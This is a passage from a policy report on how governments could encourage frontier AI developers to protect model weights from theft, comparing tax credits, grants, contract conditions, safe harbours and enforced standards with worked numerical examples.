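In the 2017 draft, the agency wants convictions, and a high-priority case ends in one if and only if the company had high security. If security was low, the stolen information fails the "reasonable measures" test and does not legally count as a trade secret. The agency would like to concentrate on well-protected victims, but it cannot tell which victims those are.

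Suppose first that every theft becomes public. Companies gain nothing by keeping quiet, so all of them report, and a report reveals nothing about the victim's security. Let m be what the agency loses by neglecting a winnable case, and w what it loses by pursuing a hopeless one. High priority is worthwhile only if αm is greater than (1 − α)w, which means

α > w / (w + m)

Suppose pursuing a hopeless case wastes 3 units of effort and neglecting a winnable one loses 2. More than 60 per cent of companies must then have high security before the agency takes any report seriously. Below that share, even a careful company gets little help. Basuchoudhary and Searle suspect that companies would then see less point in high security, so the share that have it would fall further.

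If a theft stays secret unless the company reports it, a company with low security keeps quiet, because a report would bring bad publicity and no conviction. Every report therefore comes from a company with high security, so the agency gives all reports high priority. Companies with high security know this and report thefts. Basuchoudhary and Searle infer that companies are more likely to invest in security when they can keep breaches private.

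That inference goes beyond the model, which takes each company's security as given. The 2017 draft raises the opposite possibility, that the threat of publicity might persuade companies to protect themselves better, and it considers a legal duty to report. Either effect is plausible, and the game cannot show which is stronger.

The agency in the game also cares only about convictions, so a theft that nobody reports does it no harm. But a government would want to know at once if frontier weights were stolen, even with nobody to arrest, because it might have to prepare for whoever now had the model. There are also so few frontier developers that officials could inspect their security directly instead of guessing from a report.

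The game is still a useful warning about legal remedies. If the police help firms regardless of how good their security is, that help may replace the firms' own efforts. Making it conditional on good security rewards firms for investing. Basuchoudhary and Searle cite earlier theoretical work in which stronger enforcement leads firms to protect themselves less.

### How large theft losses are

Advocates of public support often begin with very large estimates of losses from trade secret theft. *How to Safeguard Trade Secrets* (Passman, 2014) put these losses at 1 to 3 per cent of GDP in the United States and other advanced economies. According to Basuchoudhary and Searle, the underlying report used research spending and white-collar crime as proxies instead of counting thefts.

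Another popular figure for the cost of trade secret theft to the US economy is $600 billion a year. Chivvis's *Striking the Balance in Trade Secret and Corporate Espionage Disputes* traces it to a 2017 report by the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, which estimated that the cost could be "as much as" that. The Cipher Brief attributes the figure to the FBI and all the theft to Chinese actors, and it gives the cost as "nearly $600 billion", which turns an upper limit into something close to a central estimate.

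*Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* (Ciuriak and Ptashkina, 2021), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that such numbers are far too high. It starts with the $128.7 billion that Americans earned in 2019 by licensing intellectual property abroad, and assumes that secrets leak at the same rate that US retailers lose stock, 1.62 per cent. That gives about $2.1 billion, or 0.01 per cent of GDP, which is at most a hundredth of Passman's figure.

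| Estimate | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 per cent of GDP a year | Trade secret theft in advanced economies | Rests on research spending and white-collar crime |
| Up to $600 billion a year | Trade secret theft from the United States | An upper limit, often quoted without the "up to" |
| $375 billion to $575 billion | Cybercrime worldwide | Includes financial crime and recovery costs |
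| About $2.1 billion in 2019 | US trade secrets leaking abroad | Borrows its loss rate from shops |

The worldwide figure comes from a 2014 report by the security company McAfee and the Center for Strategic and International Studies. *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* explains that the figure also leaves out trade secrets that employees take with them when they change jobs, which Ciuriak and Ptashkina consider the most important way trade secrets leave a company.

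The low estimate is no more reliable than the high ones. There is no obvious reason to expect spies to steal secrets at the same rate that shops lose stock. Licensing income also excludes secrets that a company never licenses, which usually include a frontier developer's weights. The hundredfold difference between the estimates mostly shows how little anyone knows. None of them includes the harm people could do with a stolen model, so even an accurate estimate would not be enough to determine whether AI developers spend too little.

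Ciuriak and Ptashkina also think the harm to a country is smaller than the harm to the robbed firm, because leaked knowledge increases competition and lowers prices, including for consumers in the country that lost the secret. They argue that most leaks happen when people move between employers in the same country, which spreads knowledge and helps the whole economy, and that poorer countries that acquire technology grow richer and import more.

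They also doubt that a thief can do much with an isolated secret. A company that wants a new capability usually also needs skilled staff and unwritten know-how, which is why companies often buy an entire competitor. This argument applies fairly well to algorithmic secrets, but not to weights, which a thief with enough computing power can use immediately.

There is historical evidence that a state can profit from stolen know-how. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses records of the information that informants supplied to East Germany's foreign intelligence service between 1970 and 1989. It compares the amount of information supplied about each industry with the gap between West and East German productivity in that industry. The gap narrowed where East Germany obtained more information.

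Spying therefore helped East German industry, contrary to the idea that isolated secrets are of little use. But the narrower gap with West Germany measures what East Germany gained, and West German firms may have lost much less, especially where they did not compete with East German firms for customers. The study also doesn't measure military harm, which is the larger concern with AI.

### How AI changes the cost of attack and defence

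All of these arguments depend on an assumption about what it costs to break into a network, and AI is lowering that cost. In one test that The Cipher Brief describes, a model took more than 246 steps to get into a simulated version of the network that hackers breached at the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Attackers have also used AI against real targets. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, Anthropic said in a filing that a Chinese state-supported group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology firms and government agencies. Anthropic identified the group in September 2025 and calls this the first recorded large-scale cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention.

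Only a small number of those attempts succeeded, and a frontier developer is probably a harder target than most. But a thief can keep trying after many failures when a machine does most of the work. People with little money or expertise may soon be able to carry out attacks that once needed a skilled team, and some of them would use stolen weights in ways that hurt others far more than the developer.

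AI can make some defences cheaper too. Companies already use models to test networks and find software flaws, as The Cipher Brief notes, so a developer can look for its own weaknesses before a thief does. According to figures Nevo cites, the share of companies with AI-powered systems for managing cybersecurity rose from 17 per cent in May 2023 to 55 per cent in August 2024, though these figures don't measure how well the systems work. Models that write code can also help with formal verification, proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. This has traditionally been slow work for specialists, and Nevo wants methods that organisations without them can use.

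Such proofs can eliminate some of the flaws attackers exploit, but they don't stop a bribed employee or protect a forgotten copy of the weights. When the software is widely shared, the proofs also benefit its other users, so a developer that paid for the proofs would capture only part of their value.

The formula from the previous section roughly shows how the two trends combine. With that breach function, the shortfall is proportional to the square root of v/a, where v is the chance that an attack succeeds against existing defences and a is the productivity of security spending. If AI doubles v from 30 to 60 per cent and nothing else changes, the shortfall in the original example grows from $548 million to $775 million. If AI instead makes security spending ten times as productive, the shortfall drops to $173 million. If AI doubles both v and a, the shortfall stays at $548 million.

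Nobody knows which effect will be larger, but Nevo expects attackers to benefit first. They can use a new tool against existing weaknesses immediately, while defenders have to evaluate it, get approval and install it in systems that people depend on. For example, formally verified software protects a developer only after its engineers have replaced their existing software with it.

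## Choosing between tax credits, grants, contracts and legal protection

A government that wants frontier developers to spend more on security can pay part of the cost, do some of the work itself, attach security conditions to something developers want, or change their liability after a theft. American officials, researchers and advocacy groups have proposed all four. The proposals differ in cost and in the kind of security they can produce, and the most direct tax proposal would do little to protect model weights.

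### A 25 per cent credit for research

In March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to create a 25 per cent tax credit for AI security research and responsible development. Its proposal, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, would let a developer claim the credit only if its qualifying spending rose from the previous year. The developer would also have to publish its findings, redacting anything that might help an attacker, and maintain a public policy on how it would handle the risks of more capable models. The Treasury and the IRS would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years.

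Eight areas of research would qualify: governance, security, safety, bias and fairness, alignment with human values, transparency, data privacy, and collaboration between people and AI. Only security explicitly includes protection against unauthorised access, and it also covers adversarial attacks, such as inputs designed to make a model misbehave. A developer could claim the whole credit for fairness research without making its weights harder to steal. The group's two motivating examples, OpenAI's closure of a safety team and its hurried testing of GPT-4o, don't involve theft.

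The credit's focus on research also limits its usefulness. To move from SL2 to SL3, a developer mostly has to install and run existing measures, such as software that restricts access to the weights. This costs money and slows people down, but it yields few findings to publish. The credit is better suited to shared tools such as formally verified software, because other companies can use the published results.

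The proposal is also unclear about how much a firm would get. *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel's explanation for the same group, uses the example of a company with $1 billion of income and $40 million of qualifying spending. Haykel applies the 25 per cent rate to the full $40 million, although the baseline rule is supposed to avoid subsidising existing work. Haykel then treats the resulting $10 million as income exempt from tax, which is worth much less than $10 million off the tax bill. If the company paid tax at 21 per cent and its baseline were the $30 million it spent the year before, its benefit could be anywhere from about $0.5 million to $10 million, depending on how the proposal is read.

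| Reading of the proposal | Value to the company |
|---|---|
| 25 per cent of all qualifying spending, taken off the tax bill | $10 million |
| 25 per cent of the increase, taken off the tax bill | $2.5 million |
| 25 per cent of all qualifying spending, as tax-exempt income | $2.1 million |

The baseline rule is a problem on any of these readings, because the baseline rises with the company's own spending. Suppose a company raises its budget from $30 million to $40 million and keeps it there for ten years. It spends an extra $100 million but qualifies only in the first year, because after that its spending no longer exceeds the previous year's. If the credit covers only the increase, the company gets $2.5 million towards that $100 million. A developer that builds an isolated network in one year and only runs it the next would have the same problem.

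Many AI developers have research budgets that are growing quickly anyway, so they would qualify every year without changing their plans, and much of the credit could be a windfall. Developers making losses might get nothing, although Haykel suggests that Congress could make the credit refundable or let firms sell it.

The proposal's main attraction was political. Axios reported that the group would press Republicans to include the credit in a budget reconciliation bill, when the party had almost no interest in new AI rules. The credit does not appear to be in the law Congress passed in July 2025.

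That law did help research in general. According to the accounting firm UHY, companies can again deduct the full cost of domestic research in the year they incur it, which gives them the tax saving sooner but doesn't increase it. UHY also writes that custom security software often qualifies for the existing research credit, though an accounting firm has some reason to interpret the rules generously. If UHY is right, developers can already claim public money for some of their security work.

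### What federal departments concluded in 2013

The US government had considered tax incentives for cybersecurity long before this proposal. In February 2013, Executive Order 13636 directed three departments to recommend incentives for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, to adopt voluntary security standards. The Department of Homeland Security's analysis of the options, *Executive Order 13636* (2013), found that six of eight earlier sets of proposals had recommended tax incentives.

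The department, however, rated grants in the top tier for both effectiveness and efficiency and tax incentives in the second tier for both. The only other top-tier option was letting companies with regulated prices recover the cost from customers, which does not help AI developers because they set their own prices.

One argument against tax incentives was that a tax credit reimburses a company after it has paid for the work, while a grant can arrive beforehand. The delay would hardly matter to a developer as rich as Anthropic, but it could matter to a small one.

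The department also worried about waste, arguing that tax credits and subsidies partly fund security that firms had already planned and give firms less reason to look for cheaper methods. In a hypothetical case, one developer needs $50 million to reach SL3 and another needs $200 million.

- If the government reimburses the full cost, it pays $250 million, and neither firm gains anything by economising.
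- If it offers a fixed grant of $200 million to any firm that reaches SL3, both firms keep whatever they save, but the government pays $400 million for $250 million of work.

A tax credit reimburses part of what a firm spends. With a 25 per cent credit, the firm keeps 75 cents of every dollar it saves, so it still has a fairly strong reason to economise.

The department's literature review describes two ways to reduce the waste. The government can let each firm choose between a fixed payment and reimbursement of its costs, expecting low-cost firms to take the fixed payment. It can also pay for each step of improvement, so that a firm starting from a low level gets something before it meets the full standard. RAND's security levels could serve as the steps if someone could verify them reliably. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials could also negotiate a separate grant with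 each, which would be impractical for thousands of utilities.

In a shorter summary, the Department of Homeland Security listed six kinds of incentive for further analysis:

- grants,
- cost recovery through regulated prices,
- liability protection tied to insurance,
- priority for technical help,
- procurement rules,
- simpler regulation.

The list did not include tax incentives, but the summary did suggest making security a condition of federal grants for infrastructure projects. The same approach could also work for AI data centres.

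The other two departments did not support tax incentives any more clearly. The Department of Commerce's *Recommendations to the President on Incentives* called for "no further study" of them, because the companies and groups the department had consulted disagreed on whether to use them and which kind. The Treasury Department assessed seven options and thought five worth pursuing. Its general principles were that an incentive should match the size of the shortfall in security spending, protect taxpayers and lead companies to spend more of their own money. The Treasury's tax office also gave Homeland Security a review of research credits, which found mixed results, including signs that some firms had relabelled ordinary spending as research.

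The departments made these judgements quickly and without tests. The order gave them 120 days, and nobody could estimate the cost of adopting the security standards because the standards did not exist yet. In March 2024, a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications took a different view and recommended tax deductions or grants for organisations that follow good security practice, according to MeriTalk. The committee wanted to close the gap between what some organisations spend and what national security requires. Nevo makes the same argument about AI.

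### Security that the government provides itself

A subsidy can only help a developer buy things that are for sale. Nevo's programme for reaching SL5 concentrates on things the market doesn't offer, and the government would do most of the work. The National Security Agency would share with AI companies its techniques for auditing software, and other agencies would release or license technology that protects hardware from tampering. Officials would also develop background checks for staff with access to sensitive systems, which might require changes to employment law.

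In the government's mock attacks, the attackers would break into buildings, exploit zero-days, and log in as real employees to see how much damage a disloyal one could do. Developers would then have to fix critical flaws quickly. A company could not easily hire anyone to simulate an attack by a foreign intelligence service, however large its tax credit.

The largest part of the programme is a set of secure data centres, which Nevo would build in stages.

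1. Federal agencies study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible and whether they could convert existing buildings.
2. The defence or energy department backs small prototypes, which can run finished models but cannot carry out the main stage of training.
3. The government and industry build full-scale centres for tens of billions of dollars. The government owns them, and public-private partnerships operate them, much as they do the national laboratories.

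That price is far above the $995 million that was best for society in the invented example, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. A secure data centre also does useful computing, and a company might have built an ordinary one anyway. The relevant cost is only what security adds, which Nevo does not estimate.

In an emergency, the prototype buildings could also house a model found after training to be dangerous or strategically important. By then, however, its weights would have been on less secure machines for months and might already have been stolen. The buildings would also do little to protect algorithmic secrets, because the engineers who know them would still know them after leaving work.

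Under Nevo's approach, developers do not have to use all the tools at once. This avoids much of the delay that discourages firms from investing in security now, but it relies on someone recognising when to raise security.

The government could provide help more cheaply by bringing AI companies into an existing federal programme. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the government to designate the AI sector, including model weights, as critical infrastructure. According to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), the status brings services that are often free, such as security software, help after an attack and threat intelligence tailored to the company. The group wants the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which already looks after eight of the 16 designated sectors, to take the lead.

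The group's main argument for designation is that an attack on a few widely used models could disrupt many other industries. Disruption is a different problem from theft, and services designed to keep systems running may do little to keep weights secret. Threat intelligence is probably the most useful part of designation, because companies cannot collect it themselves. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that frontier models would probably be designated one day, perhaps within an existing sector, but he predicted a bureaucratic fight over who would lead.

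There is little evidence that free help changes what companies do. The Department of Homeland Security found only two relevant studies, neither about cybersecurity. In one, an environmental programme for metal finishers gave small firms useful knowledge but failed to enlist many medium-sized ones. Frontier developers already employ skilled security staff, so generic advice would add little. Developers may also have declined to adopt a security measure because it slows research, and free help does not offset that delay.

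### Conditions on contracts, land and tax relief

A government can avoid new spending by attaching security terms to things it already buys or gives away. The simplest case is a federal contract. Mitch and colleagues describe a version in which the government would extend its existing clearance programme for cloud services to AI developers. Outside assessors would audit each developer, and any that failed could lose its authorisation.

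The strength of this incentive depends on how much developers want the business. Nevo cites $4.6 billion for AI-related federal contracts in August 2023, after very rapid growth. Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Federal spending on AI has presumably grown since 2023, but a leading developer could still decide that a demanding contract isn't worth the trouble. Because the scheme is voluntary, Mitch and colleagues expect this to keep its standards low.

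A contract could also protect the government's data without protecting all copies of the model weights. The requirements in Mitch and colleagues' version would depend partly on how sensitive that data is. A developer could meet them by running a secure copy of its model for federal users while keeping other copies of the same weights on less secure systems. A contract meant to prevent theft of the weights would have to cover every copy.

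Developers may want other kinds of support much more than contracts. For example, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI asks U.S. to expand CHIPS Act tax credit* reports that OpenAI asked the Trump administration to extend Congress's 25 per cent tax credit for investment in semiconductor manufacturing to AI servers, data centres and electrical equipment. The change would probably need a new law, and Congress could add security terms to it.

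A 25 per cent credit on a $10 billion data centre would be worth $2.5 billion. In the invented example, raising security spending to the best level for society cost the developer an extra $548 million and left it $274 million worse off after counting its own reduced risk. If that spending were a condition of the data-centre credit, the developer would still gain more than $2.2 billion overall. A 25 per cent credit on the extra security alone would be worth $137 million, half of the developer's loss.

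The security looks cheap only if the government would have granted the larger credit anyway. If the government introduces the credit mainly to obtain the security, it pays $2.5 billion for something worth far less.

Public land offers similar leverage. An executive order in January 2025 made federal sites available for AI data centres (CNAS, 2025), but President Trump revoked it in July 2025. Because a new president can revoke such orders, a government that wants lasting security terms would do better to write them into law or into the leases.

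A security condition attached to land or electricity would also apply most naturally to the site that receives the support, so it might protect the new data centre but not the company's offices, where many algorithmic secrets are. Such support is usually meant to speed up construction, and officials under pressure to finish a project may be tempted to waive terms that delay it.

Incentives can reward companies for sharing information as well as for improving security. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) suggests that companies could tell the government about AI systems they use only internally, in return for access to energy and help with security. These systems may be more capable than anything on sale, and therefore more attractive to thieves. Officials may not currently know that a particular model exists, which makes it hard to judge how much protection it needs.

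### Safe harbours

Legal protection costs the government almost nothing. Clinton, who heads the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, proposes a safe harbour for AI companies that adopt recognised security standards. The proposal is modelled on the SAFETY Act, a 2002 law that limits lawsuits against sellers of approved anti-terrorism technology. Clinton considers a safe harbour the most effective way to change companies' behaviour and would keep tax incentives and grants mainly for smaller firms that lack capital. The proposal addresses cyber risk from AI in general, rather than theft of weights.

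A safe harbour is valuable only to a firm that expects to be sued. Suppose courts would make the developer in the invented example pay a tenth of the $30 billion that a theft costs other people. Its potential loss rises from $10 billion to $13 billion, so it spends about $525 million on security instead of $448 million, and the risk of theft is 4.8 per cent. Its total cost, including security and the expected loss, is about $1,149 million.

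Now suppose that the law removes this liability for any firm that spends at least z million dollars on approved security. A firm that complies faces only its own $10 billion loss, so its total cost in millions of dollars is

z + 3,000 / (0.01z + 1)

This stays below $1,149 million until z reaches about $825 million, so the developer would accept a standard costing up to that amount, which would cut the risk of theft to 3.2 per cent. The safe harbour can add up to $377 million to the developer's security budget, compared with $77 million under ordinary liability alone, because meeting the standard removes the whole liability.

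The same calculation shows that a safe harbour can reduce spending if its standard is too low. If meeting the standard costs only $300 million, the developer exceeds it and spends $448 million in total, the amount that suits its own interests. That is $77 million less than it would have spent without a safe harbour.

Nobody knows whether a tenth is a realistic share. People harmed by a foreign intelligence service's use of a stolen model may never find out that the model was involved, and even if they do, they may have no claim against the developer. If lawsuits are unlikely, the safe harbour is worthless to developers, even if its standard is sensible.

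Property developers seem to value legal protection from liability when the threat of liability is real. The studies that the Department of Homeland Security reviewed found this among firms considering contaminated land, especially inexperienced ones. But liability gives a company too little reason to guard against a catastrophe whose damages would exceed its assets, because it cannot pay more than it owns.

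A safe harbour also moves some of the cost onto the victims, who lose the right to claim damages. The department's 2013 version would require companies to carry insurance before applying for protection. That might preserve some compensation for victims, and insurers would have their own reasons to check the companies' security.

### Subsidies compared with fines

A fine makes failure more expensive, while a subsidy makes protection cheaper. Tsoy compares the two in a model where one AI provider sells access to several competing firms. The firms lose money when the AI makes mistakes, and they can reduce the mistakes by paying for more safety training. As long as the firms do some of this training themselves, the total level of safety investment is

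k = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here b is the cost of errors that more training could remove, λ is the price of a unit of training, A measures how strongly a firm's profits depend on its costs, and β measures how quickly errors fall as training increases.

A fine raises b and a subsidy lowers λ. The formula depends only on the ratio of b to λ, so doubling b has the same effect as halving λ. When β is 1, either change raises safety investment by about 41 per cent. But fines reduce companies' profits and may slow the adoption of AI, while subsidies raise profits and require public money. A government could recover some of that money by taxing the companies that benefit.

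In the model, a subsidy can also go to the wrong company. If only the provider receives one, it does more safety training, but the firms that use its AI model may do less of their own in response. As long as those firms still do some, the total amount of safety training does not change. Something similar could happen in security if, for example, a government pays to secure a cloud provider and the AI developer that rents its computers then relaxes its own precautions.

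Tsoy's model covers everyday failures such as toxic answers and bad advice, but not catastrophic risks or theft. Customers usually notice everyday failures, whereas a careful thief may leave no trace. If the government learned of only one theft in four, a fine would have to be four times as large to have the same average effect, and it might then exceed what the company could pay. A fine for poor security, whether or not a theft has occurred, avoids this problem but requires inspections.

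Subsidies don't depend on anyone detecting a theft, because the government pays for security measures. But a company can collect the money for ones that don't work.

### RAND's four models and recent US policy

Mitch and colleagues describe four ways to govern AI security, which differ mainly in how much choice they leave to companies. They drew on 17 interviews and seven existing US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care. Their ratings are judgements about schemes that do not yet exist.

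| Model | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Moderate |
| Certification run by industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

Enforced standards would require a new law and a new institute in the Commerce Department, with inspections, government break-in tests and penalties that rise with the seriousness of the offence. They would cover every developer of high-risk models. Of the four options, this is the only one that Mitch and colleagues expect to defend against foreign states. Under industry certification, a consortium would set the rules and publish a register of firms that passed. Its main sanction would be removal from the register, a mild penalty if customers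 ignore the register. Under the last option, companies would choose which measures to adopt, and the government would help in areas such as vetting staff.

Mitch and colleagues did not include large payments to developers in any of the models, so the ratings may overstate the conflict between security and a light burden. A government could enforce strict standards and use grants to cover part of the cost, which would ease the burden without leaving security to each firm's discretion. If the standards applied to all the leading developers, they would also remove the fear of falling behind a less careful rival. But money alone would not prevent research delays, and strict domestic rules would not slow foreign competitors.

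US policy seemed to be moving towards more oversight during 2026. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-run body that supervises American stockbrokers. This resembles RAND's industry certification, but brokers generally have to belong to FINRA to deal with the public. An AI regulator that fully copied FINRA would therefore not have to rely on companies joining voluntarily.

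By October the administration had its own framework for AI models, but it had not published the text, and even the range of models covered was unclear. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the framework as a de facto licensing system. If developers needed approval to release a model, and good security was a condition of approval, they would have a stronger incentive to protect their models than any tax credit under discussion would give them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the framework deals with theft until the text is public.

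On 30 November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the US government should treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. Taken literally, this would favour enforced standards and direct government help over a tax credit, which only lowers the cost of security and leaves the decision to the company.

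The table compares the instruments by who would bear the cost, which developers they would affect and what they would leave undone.

| Instrument | Who pays | Who is reached | What it cannot buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit for security research | Taxpayers and the developer | Firms with rising research budgets, and with tax to pay unless the credit is refundable | Routine protection that produces no research |
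| Fixed grant for meeting a standard | Taxpayers | Firms that apply and can prove they comply | Effort beyond the standard |
| Government test attacks and secure data centres | Taxpayers | Firms willing to let agencies in | Protection for know-how that staff carry with them |
| Critical infrastructure status | Taxpayers, through agency budgets | Designated firms that use the services | Willingness to accept slower research |
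| Condition on federal contracts | The developer, and the government if prices rise | Firms that want federal business | Security at firms that can do without it |
| Condition on land, power or other tax relief | The developer, out of the value of the support | Firms that need the support | Security at sites outside the deal |
| Safe harbour | Victims who can no longer sue | Firms that expect lawsuits | Protection against harm that nobody would sue over |
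| Fine after a theft | The developer | Firms whose thefts come to light | Deterrence where theft stays hidden |
| Standards that the government enforces | The developer, and taxpayers for inspections | Every firm above the legal threshold | Defences that nobody has developed yet |

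## Setting the rate and estimating the response

A tax credit lowers the price of security, so its effect depends on how strongly developers respond to a lower price. Nobody has measured that response for AI developers, but studies of tax incentives for research and equipment give a rough idea of how large it might be. The hypothetical example from earlier sections shows which numbers matter.

### What a 25 per cent credit buys

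Without a subsidy, the firm in the example spends $448 million on security and accepts a 5.5 per cent risk of theft. A 25 per cent volume credit, paid promptly and in full, cuts the price of a dollar of security to 75 cents. The firm therefore goes on spending until its last dollar saves only 75 cents of its own expected loss. For any credit rate s, it stops where

−S′ × P = 1 − s

With the same breach function as before, and amounts in millions of dollars:

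- avP / (az + 1)² = 0.75, so az + 1 = √(30 / 0.75) = √40 ≈ 6.32.
- z ≈ 532, and S ≈ 0.047.

Spending rises by $85 million and the risk of theft falls to 4.7 per cent. The credit costs the government $133 million, a quarter of the $532 million total. About $112 million of that is a windfall, because it subsidizes the $448 million the firm would have spent anyway. Each dollar of public money adds about 64 cents of security spending.

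The credit can still be worthwhile, even though it is an expensive way to raise security budgets. The windfall is a transfer from taxpayers to the firm and uses up no labour or equipment. The extra $85 million of security cuts other people's expected losses by $220 million, more than the $133 million that taxpayers pay. This assumes that a theft would cost other people $30 billion. If it would cost them less than about $18 billion, taxpayers would pay more than other people gained.

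An ideal incremental credit would pay only for spending above $448 million. The firm would have the same incentive to spend each extra dollar and would still spend $532 million, but the government would pay only $21 million. For the $133 million that the volume credit costs, the government could offer an incremental credit of about 53 per cent, which would add $251 million of security spending, about three times what the volume credit adds. But officials would have to know what the firm would have spent without the credit.

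Research delays make either kind of credit weaker. If each dollar spent on security also causes a dollar's worth of delay, a 25 per cent credit cuts the full price only from $2.00 to $1.75. The firm's security budget then rises from $287 million to $314 million, so a volume credit costs the government about $79 million and adds $27 million in security spending.

### The rate that closes the gap

The best spending for society in the example is $995 million. To get the firm there, the credit has to make it behave as if it bore everyone's losses. Society wants spending to continue until −S′ × (P + X) = 1, while the firm stops at −S′ × P = 1 − s. Both conditions hold at the same level of spending when

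s = X / (P + X)

The right rate is therefore the share of the loss that other people bear. In the example, that is $30 billion of the $40 billion, or 75 per cent.

| Credit rate | Firm spends | Risk left | Cost as a volume credit | Cost as an ideal incremental credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $448 million | 5.5% | nothing | nothing |
| 25% | $532 million | 4.7% | $133 million | $21 million |
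| 50% | $675 million | 3.9% | $337 million | $113 million |
| 75% | $995 million | 2.7% | $747 million | $411 million |

The formula for s doesn't contain a, the productivity of security spending, so officials can set the rate without knowing how well security works. But they need to know how the loss divides between the firm and other people. The right rate would be 25 per cent if the firm stood to lose $90 billion and other people $30 billion, but 97.5 per cent if the firm stood to lose $10 billion and other people $390 billion. Both divisions are possible, given how little anyone knows about the harm from stolen weights.

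High rates also create two problems that the formula leaves out. At a rate of 75 per cent, the firm pays only a quarter of any price increase, so it has little reason to bargain with suppliers. It also gains much more from relabelling other spending as security than it would at a low rate.

Research credits have much lower rates, even in proposals that assume large benefits to other people. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) calculates that a 21 per cent credit would be right if research returned four times as much to society as to the company. It assumes that research loses 17.45 per cent of its value each year, so a company has to earn about 24 cents a year on each dollar it invests, of which 17 cents replace the lost value and 7 cents are the return. The fourfold ratio applies only to the return, so the credit has to reduce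 the 7 cents to a quarter. This lowers the total from about 24 cents to 19, a fall of 21 per cent. In the security example, society also gains four times as much as the firm, but the ratio applies to the whole saving, so it would be wrong to use the research rate for security.

### Baselines that move

The easiest baseline to observe is the firm's spending in the previous year, as in the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation. If the credit covers only spending above that baseline, it is a much weaker incentive than its 25 per cent rate suggests.

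1. The firm spends an extra dollar this year and receives 25 cents.
2. That dollar raises next year's baseline by a dollar, so next year's credit is 25 cents smaller.
3. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, losing 25 cents next year is equivalent to losing 22.7 cents today.
4. The firm gains 2.3 cents, so the credit is really worth about 2.3 per cent.

This assumes that the firm will also exceed its baseline next year. If it won't, it loses nothing by having a higher baseline, so it can gain by varying its spending from year to year. A firm that alternates between spending $348 million and $548 million collects $50 million every second year, while a firm that spends a steady $448 million gets nothing, although both spend the same on average. A firm couldn't sensibly hire guards only in alternate years, but it could bunch its equipment purchases.

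The research credit that Congress created in 1981 used a moving baseline, paying 25 per cent of a company's research spending above its average for the previous three years. An extra dollar of research raised the baseline by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years, which reduced later credits. At a 10 per cent discount rate, the credit was therefore worth only about 4.3 per cent of extra spending to a company whose research was growing moderately. In 1989 Congress switched to a baseline that depended on the company's recent sales and the share of sales it had spent on research in the mid-1980s, so doing more research no longer raised a company's baseline.

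The current credit has two main versions. One pays 20 per cent of research spending above a baseline, which cannot be less than half of the company's research spending this year. The Congressional Research Service estimates that this minimum applies to 98 per cent of corporations. For them, each extra dollar of research raises the baseline by 50 cents, so the credit is worth 10 per cent. The other version pays 14 per cent of research spending above half the average of the previous three years. Its value falls to about 8 per cent because spending this year raises the baseline in later years. The average value across both versions is 8.2 per cent after allowing for limits on contract research. The agency concludes that the credit targets new research no better than a flat credit on all research would.

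A fixed baseline avoids these problems but quickly goes out of date in a fast-growing industry. If the developer's potential loss doubled to $20 billion, it would spend $675 million without any subsidy. With a 25 per cent credit and the old baseline of $448 million, it would spend $794 million and receive $87 million, of which $57 million would be a windfall.

Setting the baseline too high is worse. If officials overestimate what the original firm would have spent and set the baseline at $490 million, the firm would have to spend an extra $42 million without help before earning any credit. It would do better to ignore the credit and stay at $448 million. In this example, the credit stops working once the baseline exceeds about $487 million, an error of 9 per cent. Officials who worry about that will set baselines low and accept some windfall.

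### Protection that comes in steps

In the example, the smooth curve means the firm can buy slightly more protection for slightly more money. That may not be true of protection against a state, because a half-finished isolated network provides little protection.

Suppose a developer could stop a state attacker only by spending $5 billion on an isolated facility, which would reduce its own expected loss by $3 billion. It wouldn't build the facility without a credit, or with a 25 per cent credit, which would lower its cost only to $3.75 billion. At 40 per cent, its cost would fall to $3 billion and it would break even. Any credit above that rate is more than the developer needs.

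If the facility also reduces other people's expected losses by $9 billion, it is well worth building. Officials who knew all these figures could offer a grant of slightly over $2 billion, payable when the facility passes inspection. But they will probably know less about the developer's costs and benefits than the developer does. The advantage of a credit equal to the external share, again 75 per cent, is that the developer would pay a quarter of the cost and receive a quarter of the benefit, so it would build the facility only if the total benefit exceeded the total cost. However, the government would pay $3.75 billion for a project that a grant of slightly over $2 billion would have secured.

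Developers also differ in how much they expect a facility to save them. For the same $5 billion facility, a 25 per cent credit would persuade a developer that expected to save $4 billion. One that expected to save $6 billion would have built the facility anyway and would receive $1.25 billion as a windfall. The effect of a modest credit therefore depends on how many developers expect savings slightly below the cost, and with so few frontier developers, there could easily be none.

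If the credit pays out each year, the developer could also collect it on the first $2 billion of work and then abandon the project. Taxpayers would have paid part of the cost without anyone gaining protection against state attackers. Paying the credit on completion avoids this, but the developer has to finance the work until then.

### How firms have responded to tax incentives

Economists usually describe the response to a tax incentive as an elasticity. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1 per cent fall in the after-tax cost of an activity raises spending on it by about 2 per cent. If the elasticity stayed the same at every level of spending, a 25 per cent volume credit would have the following effects on a firm that already spent $448 million.

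| Elasticity | New security spending | Cost of the credit | New security per public dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
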